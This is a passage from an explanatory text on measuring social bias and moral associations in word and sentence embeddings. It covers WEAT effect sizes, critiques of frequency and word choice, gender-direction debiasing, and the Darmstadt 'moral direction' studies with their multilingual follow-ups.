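| wasp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers average +0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so the effect size is 1.90. When the target lists are equal in length, the effect size can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when all the words within each list have the same score.

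A permutation test then checks whether the result could be due to chance. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often a division gives a larger difference than the real one. Four words allow six divisions, and none of the other five gives a larger difference than flowers against insects, so the p-value is 0. Many statisticians would also count the real division, which gives a p-value of 1/6, too high to be evidence of a difference. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions, enough for the test to be informative.

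The effect size depends only on how the words' scores differ from each other. If we add 0.25 to every score in the table, all four words become closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but the effect size is still 1.90. A high effect size for flowers over insects can therefore occur whether the text presents insects as unpleasant, neutral or mildly pleasant. This matters more when the target words are people's names, because the test cannot distinguish hostility to one group from extra warmth towards the other.

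### Results from web text

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded vectors that the creators of GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, had trained on 840 billion words of web pages. This left them fewer choices to tune, and they took most of their word lists from earlier IAT studies for the same reason.

Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Three tests on gender also matched results from people:

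| Association | People tested | Effect size, IAT | Effect size, WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns of effect sizes aren't on the same scale, because the IAT divides by variation among people and the WEAT by variation among words. The comparison supports only the claim that the associations point the same way. A WEAT effect of 1.81 against an IAT effect of 0.72 does not mean that the web is more than twice as biased as the public.

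They also repeated all the tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and again found large and statistically significant effects. Since two training methods and two bodies of text gave similar results, the associations are unlikely to be a quirk of GloVe.

The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes another comparison between text and the IAT. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues used word vectors and the IAT to score 20 social categories, including Muslims, Christians, professionals and the unemployed, on warmth (friendly against unfriendly) and competence (smart against dumb). A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that the two will be unrelated or opposed, as when people think of a group as kind but incapable. In both measures, however, groups that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. The review takes this as a sign that embeddings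 capture implicit associations. Osgood's evaluation factor would also predict this correlation, since "friendly" and "smart" are both good things to be. A general good-bad scale could produce it in people and in text without any finer stereotype.

### Prejudice, fact and habits of speech

The scores are harder to interpret because they also track population statistics. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words, such as "she" and "sister", than to male ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. Scores for first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

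The same formula reproduces both racial prejudice and labour statistics. The published abstract calls some of the associations morally neutral (insects and flowers), some problematic (race and gender) and some "simply veridical", or true to how things are. The researchers sorted them using their knowledge of the world and their moral views. The cosine between "nurse" and "she" is the same whether writers believe that nursing suits women or merely describe the nurses they have met.

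An association can be accurate and still do harm. Caliskan and colleagues say that a program screening job applicants should not use the link between nursing and women, but that a program studying old job advertisements to find out who did which work should use it. They also found that Google Translate in 2016 turned the Turkish "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Turkish uses "o" for both "he" and "she", so the translation added a gender that the original did not state and that could be wrong for any particular nurse. Across the 50 occupations in their study, the gender association of the word vectors predicted the choice of pronoun almost perfectly.

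Besides prejudice and fact, a word's other senses and the topics it appears with can affect its score. As with "execute", a vector blends the different senses of a word. "Smith" is both an occupation and a common surname among white Americans, so its closeness to white surnames is weak evidence of who works in forges. A newspaper article that deplores the killing of a Black man puts his name near words for death and violence, which moves the name towards the unpleasant list even though the writer's attitude is the opposite of prejudice. "Nobody condemned the theft" showed the same problem, and here it can lead us to misdescribe a society's attitudes.

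*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) raises the related objection that a WEAT score mixes explicit and implicit bias and measures neither correctly. The IAT's designers wanted to measure attitudes that people don't openly state. Text contains both what people openly say and what their word choice reveals, and cosine similarity combines the two, so the tests are less alike than their names suggest.

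In their 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues wrote that "bias is meaning", and reserved the word "prejudice" for biases that a society finds unacceptable. They argued that nobody can use a language meaningfully without absorbing its speakers' associations, so a program that learns enough of the language will learn their prejudices too. In a blog post about the draft, Bryson (2016) based this argument on the view that a word's meaning is exactly how it is used. She argued that, by this definition, a word's meaning includes even its visceral associations.

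The argument depends on how "meaning" is defined. If the meaning of "Jamal" includes every regularity in its use, then its closeness to unpleasant words is part of its meaning by definition. Someone who thinks a name only refers to its bearer will reply that the closeness is a fact about the people who write about people named Jamal, and that a competent speaker could understand the name without knowing it. The cosine similarities are the same on both views, so they can't show which is right.

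In the same draft, Caliskan and colleagues made a more modest proposal that doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. They suggested a new null hypothesis for research on prejudice, under which researchers would check whether learning the language is enough to produce someone's biased behaviour before explaining it by ill will or institutions. They did not expect this to be true in most cases. The WEAT results make it worth checking because they show that the associations can be learned from text. They don't show that people acquire prejudice this way, since children who hear the language also see who does which jobs and how adults treat each other.

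### A century of text and the census

If vectors follow employment today, vectors made from older text should follow the employment of their time. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, tested this against the United States census. They used separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century, which earlier researchers had made from a large historical collection of American English. For each group they averaged the vectors of words that stand for it, and scored an occupation w by

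‖w − v(men)‖ − ‖w − v(women)‖

where v is the average vector and the bars stand for distance. A positive score means that the occupation is closer to the words for women.

With present-day vectors from Google News, the share of women in an occupation accounted for half the variation in its score (r² = 0.499). The correlation of 0.90 in Caliskan and colleagues' test means that it accounted for about four fifths of the variation there. The two studies used different occupations, texts and formulas, so the gap fairly indicates how much such choices affect the result. In the historical vectors, the relationship was weaker but significant in every decade from 1910 to 1990, with r² of at least 0.123.

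The relationship between an occupation's score and its share of women also stayed much the same over time. A single line fitted to all the decades accounted for 24 per cent of the variation, and adjusting for each decade separately raised that only to 30 per cent. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. On average, occupations moved closer to the words for women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered them.

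Garg and colleagues present this agreement with the census as validation, and it does validate the method as a measure of who did which work. But the more closely the method tracks employment, the less reliable it seems as a measure of attitudes. If scores fell because more women became lawyers, they would have fallen even if nobody's opinion of women had changed.

Two other findings bear more directly on attitudes. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the words for men, which employment can't explain. This could reflect an assumption that workers are men, or just that older books mention men more often. Garg and colleagues also compared the gender scores of 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", with surveys from 1977 and 1990 that asked how strongly people associated each adjective with men or women. The scores were significantly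 related to the survey answers, but r² could be as low as 0.095. So there is evidence that vectors record stereotypes of character, but it is much weaker than the evidence that they record employment.

Garg and colleagues represented ethnic groups by common surnames. The census share accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in occupation scores for Hispanic surnames and under 7 per cent for Asian ones. Professor, scientist and physicist were among the ten occupations closest to Asian surnames, which fits the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority". The method could not cover Black Americans, because they share too many surnames with white Americans.

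### Word choice and word frequency

The WEAT also has flaws unrelated to what causes the associations. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argued in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that it systematically overestimates bias. They called a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two in the co-occurrence table are equal, and showed that the WEAT can give such a word a nonzero score.

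The fault arises because the cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of the vectors. Suppose a word's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "man" and "woman". If the vector for "man" has length 4 and the one for "woman" has length 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. The word seems to lean towards men, although it is equally associated with both in the text. A vector's length depends on how often its word occurs, so the test gives the right result for unbiased words only if the attribute words on the two sides are equally frequent.

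Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this matters little in tests of gender, where "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" occur about equally often. They see more risk with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which are not matched in pairs. The racial result is therefore more at risk than the results on careers and occupations. Their proof also does not show overestimation in every case. Any error is an overestimate for a word with no real association, but the same error could equally shrink the measured association of a word that has one.

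They also found that a researcher can get almost any answer by using very short word lists. If each list contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0.

Those p-values are less alarming than they look, because two target words allow only two divisions, and the formula counts only divisions that score higher than the real one, so it can return only 0 or one half. Caliskan and colleagues used at least eight words in each list of the gender tests and took the lists from psychologists who had chosen them years earlier for a different purpose. That rules out the kind of contrivance in the door example, but the test is still sensitive to word choice. Turney and Littman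 had already found this sensitivity when they replaced their fourteen anchors and lost accuracy.

Another way to address the worry about hand-picked lists is to have a program find the associations. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a method that starts from a list of first names and searches an embedding for groups of names and the words associated with them. In three public embeddings, it found associations with race, gender, religion and age, most of which matched stereotypes that people recognised in an online survey. Such a search can also find prejudices that a researcher would not have thought to test for. For example, an American might never think to check Indian surnames for associations with caste.

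Word frequency is a serious problem when measuring racial bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues computed WEAT scores from social media posts in different metropolitan areas of the United States. The scores predicted anti-Black bias from region to region, but only because they tracked how often the names used in the test appeared in each region's posts.

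Embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and in most text unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones. A name that few people in a region write about could therefore end up closer to the unpleasant words, even if everyone who mentions it is friendly. If the results then matched a survey of attitudes, the match would look like strong validation but would be an artefact of word frequency.

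The finding concerns comparisons between regions, so it doesn't refute the effect size of 1.41 that Caliskan and colleagues found in a single collection of web pages. But names common among African Americans are probably rarer on the web, since they belong to a minority. Caliskan and colleagues chose the largest available collection partly so that uncommon names would have vectors, which reduces noise but doesn't remove the difference in frequency. A convincing test would match the two lists of names for frequency. Without one, the racial result is weaker evidence of prejudice in text than its effect size suggests. The gender results are less affected by this problem because they use more evenly matched words.

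Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the projection from the theft example, using a gender direction fitted to several word pairs. This projection corresponds to quantities in the co-occurrence table, so they could compare a word's gender association in the vectors with the association expected from the text.

On average, word2vec's skip-gram training made most words no more gendered than they were in the text. But it amplified the gender association of words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", and of stereotyped words, such as "nurse". Compression may cause this by pulling "nurse" towards other words that also lean female. Vectors therefore do not always just summarise which words occur together, and the exceptions include the words that matter most in a study of stereotypes.

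### Removing the gender direction

If a prejudice lies along one direction, a researcher might hope to delete it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this in 2016, after finding that word2vec completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They subtracted vectors within ten pairs such as "man" and "woman", and took the main direction g that the differences have in common. They then removed it from every word that is not gendered by definition:

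w′ = w − (w·g)g

where g has length 1. Afterwards the projection of "nurse" or "programmer" on g is exactly zero. They also adjusted pairs of gendered words so that each neutral word was equally close to both members. The vectors performed as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this treatment hides gender bias instead of removing it. They took the 500 words that leaned furthest towards "he" before treatment and the 500 that leaned furthest towards "she". A clustering algorithm, given no information about gender, sorted the treated vectors into two groups that matched the words' original lean in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent for the untreated vectors. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 treated words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original lean of 89 per cent of them,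 compared with 98 per cent for the untreated vectors. A second method tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training so that users can drop it. Its vectors kept even more gender information, and the classifier was correct for 97 per cent of the words.

An invented example shows why this happens. The first coordinate stands for gender, with negative values for female, the second for caring work and the third for sport. "Nurse" is at (−2, 4, 0), "caregiver" at (−1, 4, 0) and "captain" at (2, 0, 4). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 4, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). "Nurse" and "caregiver" are then identical, and "captain" is at right angles to both. Anyone who knows that "caregiver" leaned female before the change can guess the same of "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg therefore treat the gender direction as an indicator of a word's bias, not as its source.

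Ethayarajh and colleagues partly defended the method by proving that, under certain conditions, deleting the direction is equivalent to training on a text in which the words of each chosen pair are interchangeable. The guarantee covers only those pairs, so a vector can be equally close to "man" and "woman" but still closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman". They suggest that this may explain why the clusters remain.

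The words may also have clustered by topic. Those that had leaned furthest towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those furthest towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate clothing and childbirth from sport without any trace of gender in the vectors. The experiment also labelled words by their old projections, not by people's judgments. So the clusters do not prove that a belief about women has survived the treatment. Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry still holds, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer applicants whose résumés resemble those of men can use the topics to do so.

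The same caution applies to a good-bad direction. If researchers delete it, every word will project to zero on it, but this would not show that the vectors had lost the evaluations, because "theft" would still lie near "fraud" and "bribery". However, a classifier that could still pick out the bad words might be relying on crime as a topic rather than on the evaluations.

### Associations and stated answers

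Caliskan and colleagues were sceptical of deleting directions from the start, calling it "fairness through blindness". Removing an association also removes information, some of it true, and prejudice can return through related words. They suggested modelling machines on people instead, since a person may associate men with careers and still know that this is a poor basis for choosing an employee. They cited a laboratory study in which participants' IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively they behaved. They thought a machine might likewise need explicit rules about conduct in addition to what it learns from text.

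Today's chatbots are closer to this arrangement than the embeddings of the 2010s were, because their developers also use people's ratings to train them to give unprejudiced answers. An even-handed answer is evidence of how this training affected the chatbot's answers, but it doesn't show whether the associations are gone from the activations. Most of the clusters likewise remained when the projection was zero.

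The figures above can't settle this for a current model, because they come from vectors that are the same in every sentence. A researcher could record activations for pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and use a probe to test whether the model represents one applicant as less competent. The researcher would again need to control for frequency, since a probe might separate rare names from common ones. If the probe succeeded, the researcher could steer the model by shifting the activations for one name towards those for the other, and check whether it now recommends a different applicant. An association that never affected a recommendation would resemble the IAT score of somebody who treats people fairly. It would be much better evidence of prejudice than any cosine if it changed the model's recommendations while its output still endorsed equal treatment.

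## The moral direction in sentence embeddings

The WEAT scores single words, but whether an act is wrong usually depends on more than its verb. The verb "kill", for example, is harmless in "kill time" but not in "kill people". From 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany adapted the test to whole sentences and used it to look for ideas of right and wrong instead of prejudice. Their best-known result is a single direction in a sentence encoder's vectors that they call the moral direction.

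### The Moral Choice Machine

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) first made a list of actions by using WEAT to score about 20,000 verbs from a set of word2vec vectors for pleasantness. They called the 50 highest-scoring verbs Dos and the 50 lowest-scoring verbs Don'ts.

They then turned each verb into a question, such as "Should I murder?", with two possible answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a sentence encoder from Google, gave each sentence a vector, and the score for the question was

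cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer)

A fitting answer should lie closer to its question than an unfitting one. Jentzsch and colleagues combined the scores from ten questions, including "Is it okay to murder?" and "Is it good behaviour to murder?".

The Don'ts averaged −0.369 and the Dos −0.007, so many of the Dos must have been closer to "no" than to "yes". The scores are therefore useful for ranking verbs, but a negative score doesn't show that a verb is a Don't. Across the 100 verbs, the scores correlated at 0.73 with the WEAT scores, although the word vectors and the sentence encoder were trained on different texts. Jentzsch and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of people's moral choices.

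The lists of verbs support the weaker conclusion that the sentence scores agree with a measure of pleasantness, with a correlation of 0.73. The words used to sort the verbs included pleasant ones such as "rainbow" and "vacation" and unpleasant ones such as "cancer" and "poverty". The Dos include "brunch", "sightsee" and "snuggle", and the Don'ts include "suppurate", "rot" and "miscount" as well as "murder" and "torture". Some of these verbs, such as "brunch" and "suppurate", describe nothing morally right or wrong.

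In 2020, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues published a longer study with the same main title, *The Moral Choice Machine*, which added objects and circumstances to the verbs. Some results were sensible. The phrases about killing ranked, from most to least acceptable, "kill time", "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos", "kill" and "kill people". But "torture prisoners" was among the 25 most positive actions, and eating animal products scored lower than killing people.

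The researchers also found that adding positive adjectives could make the method give wrong scores. On the study's scale, "harm people" scored −0.058, one of the lowest values. "Harm good people" scored −0.035, and "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019. Most people would think it at least as bad to harm someone good and friendly. The encoder in these experiments was probably a version that begins by averaging the vectors of a sentence's words, in which case each pleasant word would move the sentence towards the pleasant side. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a version that processes words in context gave similar moral scores in the main experiments.

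The 2020 study also compared different texts by retraining the encoder on each one. The texts included Reuters news from three periods, books published between 1510 and 1899, and a collection of religious scriptures and the constitutions of 193 countries. In the news from 1987 and 1996–97, marrying and becoming a good parent were among the most positive actions. Both ranked lower in the news from 2008–09, while going to work and going to school ranked higher. In the collection of scriptures and constitutions, going to church ranked eleventh.

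These differences may not reflect changes in values, because the scores also shifted for actions that the new text never mentioned. The encoder had already learned from modern web text, and retraining changes all its vectors together, so an action's score can move even if nobody in the new text expressed a view about it. The 1987 news is especially weak evidence because it contains only about 107,000 sentences, compared with 230 million in the nineteenth-century books.

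### From answers to a direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, tried a newer encoder, Sentence-BERT. This is the language model BERT, trained further on labelled pairs of sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. With this encoder, the question-and-answer scores correlated with the WEAT scores at 0.88, up from 0.73. Schramowski and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT reflects moral values more accurately. Because the WEAT scores measure pleasantness, it is safer to say that the new encoder tracks pleasantness more closely.

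They also introduced a simpler method, adapted from the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find a gender direction. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) developed this method into a full study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022.

The method starts with 64 verbs. Some are positive, such as "thank" and "hug", some are negative, such as "kill" and "slander", and others are fairly neutral, such as "eat" and "go". The researchers put each verb into the ten questions from the Moral Choice Machine, computed a Sentence-BERT vector for each question, and averaged the ten vectors. They then applied principal component analysis to the 64 averages and took the first component as the moral direction. A phrase's score is its projection on this direction. They divided all scores by the size of the score for "kill people",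 the most extreme in their data, so that scores lie between −1 and 1. The method no longer uses the answers "yes" and "no", so it can score any sentence.

Principal component analysis uses no labels, but the moral direction it finds depends on the choice of verbs as well as on the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the vectors have two coordinates, the first for good against bad and the second for speech against physical action. "Thank" is at (3, 1), "hug" at (3, −1), "slander" at (−3, 1) and "kill" at (−3, −1). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 36 and those of the second to 4, so the first component is good against bad, and it accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. If the analysis instead uses "ask" (1, 3), "mutter" (−1, 3), "lift" (1, −3) and "drop" (−1, −3), the first component is speech against action, and "hug" and "kill" both project to −1.

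The analysis also cannot determine which end of the direction is good. In the 2019 preprint, "welcome" scored −7.9, and the researchers had to explain that negative scores stood for good actions.

In the full study, the first component accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variation among the 64 verbs. Schramowski and colleagues call this "the majority", although it is only about a quarter. To test the choice of verbs, they drew three random sets of 64 from the 1,000 most common English verbs. In these sets, the first component accounted for 14.73 per cent of the variation on average. Scores from the chosen verbs had a correlation of 0.78 with people's answers to moral questions, compared with 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01 for the random sets.

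Two of the three random sets therefore produced a rough moral scale, which suggests that evaluation is one of the larger differences between verbs in general. Both sets included some evaluative verbs, such as "forgive" in the first and "damage" in the second. But the third set contained "kill" and "suffer", and its first component was unrelated to people's answers. To find a moral scale reliably, a researcher has to start with verbs that differ mainly in how good or bad they are.

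The exact verbs matter less, since a direction computed from a completely different set of Dos and Don'ts correlated with the original at 0.92. The second and third components of the original analysis had almost no correlation with people's answers (0.03 and −0.01). No component stood out as clearly with the older Universal Sentence Encoder, where the first accounted for 12.11 per cent of the variation and the second for 7.86 per cent.

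### Agreement with people

The human answers came from 29 students at the university in Darmstadt and 234 people recruited online in ten countries, with the most from Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Both groups answered "yes" or "no" to 117 questions such as "Should I kill time?". The researchers converted the share of "yes" answers to a scale from −1 (everybody said no) to 1 (everybody said yes). The moral scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online participants, so they account for a little over 60 per cent of the variation.

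| Action | Moral score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The direction separates killing time from killing people, which a single vector for "kill" could not do. It also scores helping a thief lower than helping old people. But it scores eating meat almost as low as eating humans. Half of the students and 90 per cent of the online participants said one should eat meat, so the score matches neither group. Helping old people gets a score close to neutral, although at least 90 per cent of each group approved of it. The correlation is 0.78 despite these errors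 because the list also contains many clear cases, such as greeting friends and harming strangers, which the direction places correctly.

People's answers are also an imperfect benchmark for morality, because a person can answer "Should I?" for reasons of health, money, safety or manners as well as morality. All the students said that one should have savings, presumably because savings are prudent, and other questions were about eating dirt and travelling to North Korea. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the direction measures anything more than the pleasantness scale of the earlier studies.

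A second test used better items, taken from a set of short descriptions of behaviour published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Many of them come in pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, one sentence describes shooting a gun at a paper target 100 feet away, and the other describes shooting at a person at the same distance. Schramowski and colleagues used the moral direction to choose the better option in 966 such pairs and were right for 84 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Since both sentences in a pair have nearly the same topic, this is the best evidence in the study for the pattern claim. It isn't conclusive, because the few words that differ can decide the answer on their own. In another pair, for example, the worse sentence mentions having cheated on somebody, and "cheated" would score low in almost any sentence.

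The researchers also had BERT fill in blanks. For "Harming strangers is a ___ behaviour", its most probable words were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", after the researchers removed "common" as too general. For "Helping old people is a ___ behaviour", "dangerous" came first, ahead of "normal" and "good". The moral ordering is much easier to find in the sentence vectors than in BERT's words. But the sentence vectors came from Sentence-BERT, which had additional training on sentence pairs, and the blank-filling test used BERT without that training. It is therefore unclear how much of the moral direction depends on the additional training.

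### What the tuning contributes

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023) provided the most useful evidence on this question in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, although they mainly wanted to know whether a model trained on many languages would capture the moral norms of each or apply those of English speakers to the rest. They machine-translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, found a moral direction in each language, and compared the scores with the answers of the 234 online participants.

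The study first tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and one single-language model for each of the five languages, none of them tuned on sentence pairs. These models produce a vector for each word or piece of a word, and averaging those vectors gives a vector for the sentence. The study then repeated the test after tuning XLM-R and the single-language models on sentence pairs.

| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
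|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, untuned | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, untuned | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, untuned | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, tuned | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, tuned | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The method mostly fails without tuning, but tuning makes it work about equally well in every language. In the single-language English model, tuning raised the correlation from −0.13 to 0.86.

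The tuning data was 433,000 pairs of English sentences, with machine translations for the other languages. People had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody had labelled the sentences as morally right or wrong. Tuning moved a sentence's vector closer to the vectors of sentences that follow from it and away from those that contradict it.

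This tuning could make an existing moral ordering easier to detect. The sentences "The man is helping her" and "The man is hurting her" fit similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do, so their untuned vectors are likely to be similar. But a person who compares the two sentences may well say that they contradict each other, and tuning on such pairs would then push their vectors apart. The difference between helping and hurting would become one of the largest differences between sentences, and principal component analysis would find it. The untuned vectors could already have contained this contrast, hidden by larger differences unrelated to morality, such as how common a verb is.

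The untuned Chinese model supports this explanation. It was trained only on Chinese Wikipedia and reached 0.70, while mBERT reached 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. In these cases at least, the ordering was present before tuning and was large enough to be the first component.

However, the failures are also consistent with the view that tuning supplies some of the ordering. The labels are judgments about meaning made by people who knew that helping and hurting are opposed. The models were also tuned on translations of the same English pairs in every language, which alone could explain why the five languages gave such similar results. Hämmerl and colleagues tried to disturb the original models as little as possible, because otherwise they could not separate the effects of tuning from what the models had already learned.

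Two experiments, neither of which Hämmerl and colleagues ran, would help decide between these explanations. The first is to train a probe on the untuned vectors, using verbs that people have labelled as good or bad. Unlike principal component analysis, a probe can find a moral direction even when other differences are larger. The second is to use the same 433,000 pairs to tune a network that has never processed any other text. If that network also reached a correlation of about 0.8, the sentence pairs would be enough to produce the ordering. The existing results suggest that the ordering exists in some untuned models and that tuning makes it much easier to find. The correlation of 0.86 should not be attributed to ordinary text alone.

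The comparison between languages has a similar problem, because English may have influenced the other languages within XLM-R. The German and Chinese scores correlated with the English scores at 0.95 and 0.94 in XLM-R, but at 0.89 and 0.91 between separate single-language models. An existing version of XLM-R, tuned to give a sentence and its translation the same vector, showed correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between all five languages. Hämmerl and colleagues think that this training removed nearly all cultural differences from the model. Anyone using it to study values across cultures would find agreement that the training had created. The human benchmark can't correct for this, because the online study did not specifically recruit Arabic or Czech speakers.

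### Single words and whole sentences

Hämmerl and colleagues tested the method on ordinary sentences from film and television subtitles, pairing English with German and with Czech. A sentence and its translation should normally get similar scores. They filtered out bad translations and examined the 500 pairs with the largest differences in each comparison. These worst cases help to explain what the scores depend on, but they don't show how often the method fails. Across all the German and English subtitles, the scores correlated at 0.89 in XLM-R and 0.78 between the single-language models.

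"Traitors ... like you!" scored 0.19 in the English model and 0.72 in XLM-R, although the German version scored below zero in both models that processed it. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that the English models associated "like you" with affection. XLM-R gave "They're dying to meet you" a negative score, probably because of "dying". It also scored the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. The German model scored the phrase at −0.61.

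Other errors are harder to explain. XLM-R scored "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") at 0.90 and gave very positive scores to any Czech sentence that contained the word for "crowbar". It also scored the Czech sentence for "You're a murderer!" at 0.38, possibly because the Czech word for "murderer" resembles the Russian word for "doctor".

Most of these mistakes come from a single word or phrase that strongly affects the score regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. The adjectives that made harming people look acceptable had the same effect in the older encoder. Negation is a particular weakness, since "not" can reverse a judgment while the other words stay the same. Both Darmstadt studies, with the older encoder and BERT, found this problem, and Hämmerl and colleagues list it among the main limits of the method. Activations can in principle reflect a negation that word counts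 miss, but the subtitles show that a projection on the moral direction often misses it too.

This makes the sentence results weaker evidence for the pattern claim. If the score mostly adds up the associations of individual words, the moral direction is closer to the good-bad direction in word vectors than its name suggests. The score does more than add up words when it separates "killing time" from "killing people", but "killing time" is an idiom common enough for a model to learn as a unit.

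### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The last experiment by Hämmerl and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists have used in many countries to measure how much weight people give each of the five foundations. If the models had picked up the values of different cultures, their scores should vary between languages as people's answers vary between countries.

Hämmerl and colleagues first had to change many of the questions. The first half of the questionnaire asks how relevant certain considerations are to a person's moral judgments, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. They shortened this to "Someone suffered emotionally" and reversed the sign of the score, so that a bad score for the sentence would count as concern for suffering. They also removed negations, changing "It can never be right to kill a human being" to "It can be right to kill a human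 being" and again reversing the sign. They describe these changes as a kind of prompt engineering and acknowledge that the new sentences may imply different things.

None of the models matched the average answers in published data from the Czech Republic, Germany, the United States or China, even in the relative importance of the foundations. The scores differed between languages, but not in ways that cultural differences would explain.

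The failure is less informative than it looks, partly because the human samples came mostly from universities and leaned to the political left. In the three Western countries, answers also varied more between individuals or political camps than between countries. The experiment also compared two different quantities. A person who says that emotional suffering is highly relevant is ranking one moral concern against others, while a low score for "Someone suffered emotionally" may only reflect that suffering is unpleasant. A single axis could hardly reproduce answers about five separate concerns, so studies that look for several foundations need other methods.

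Two control questions are easier to interpret, because everybody should give the same answer. Psychologists include them to catch people who aren't paying attention. "Someone was good at math" should be morally neutral, and the English, Chinese and Czech models scored it close to zero. "It is better to do good than to do bad" should score near the maximum, but the models' scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. Hämmerl and colleagues remark that in a real survey the models might not have counted as serious respondents. The second question contains both "good" and "bad", so a method that relies on individual words has little basis for scoring it.

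### Describing norms and issuing them

Some critics object to machine-made moral judgments even when they match people's answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained on a large collection of people's moral judgments. Delphi answered questions with verdicts such as "It's bad". Its developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that its answers reflect what people think and don't prescribe what is right.

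Talat and colleagues replied that a model which produces moral judgments can't avoid being normative, because a moral judgment is a claim about what ought to happen. They also pointed out that the diversity of the data, which Delphi's developers were proud of, is useful for describing opinion but means that a model meant to give one verdict on each question has learned from contradictory rules. They didn't think averaging solves this, because in their view ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms, and an average of opinions at one moment leaves that process out. They also objected that nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts.

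Some criticism of Delphi also applies to the moral direction, even though Delphi was trained on moral labels and produces text, while the moral direction comes from models trained without such labels and produces a number. Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's data mix morality with medical advice. For example, Delphi rates drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad. The questions about savings and eating dirt have the same fault.

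Schramowski and colleagues say that they describe norms without endorsing them. They wrote this as a general disclaimer, not as a response to Talat and colleagues. They adopt a descriptive definition of morality, say that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong", and warn against using the models for advice. Hämmerl and colleagues, who cite the criticism of Delphi, likewise say that language models should not decide moral questions.

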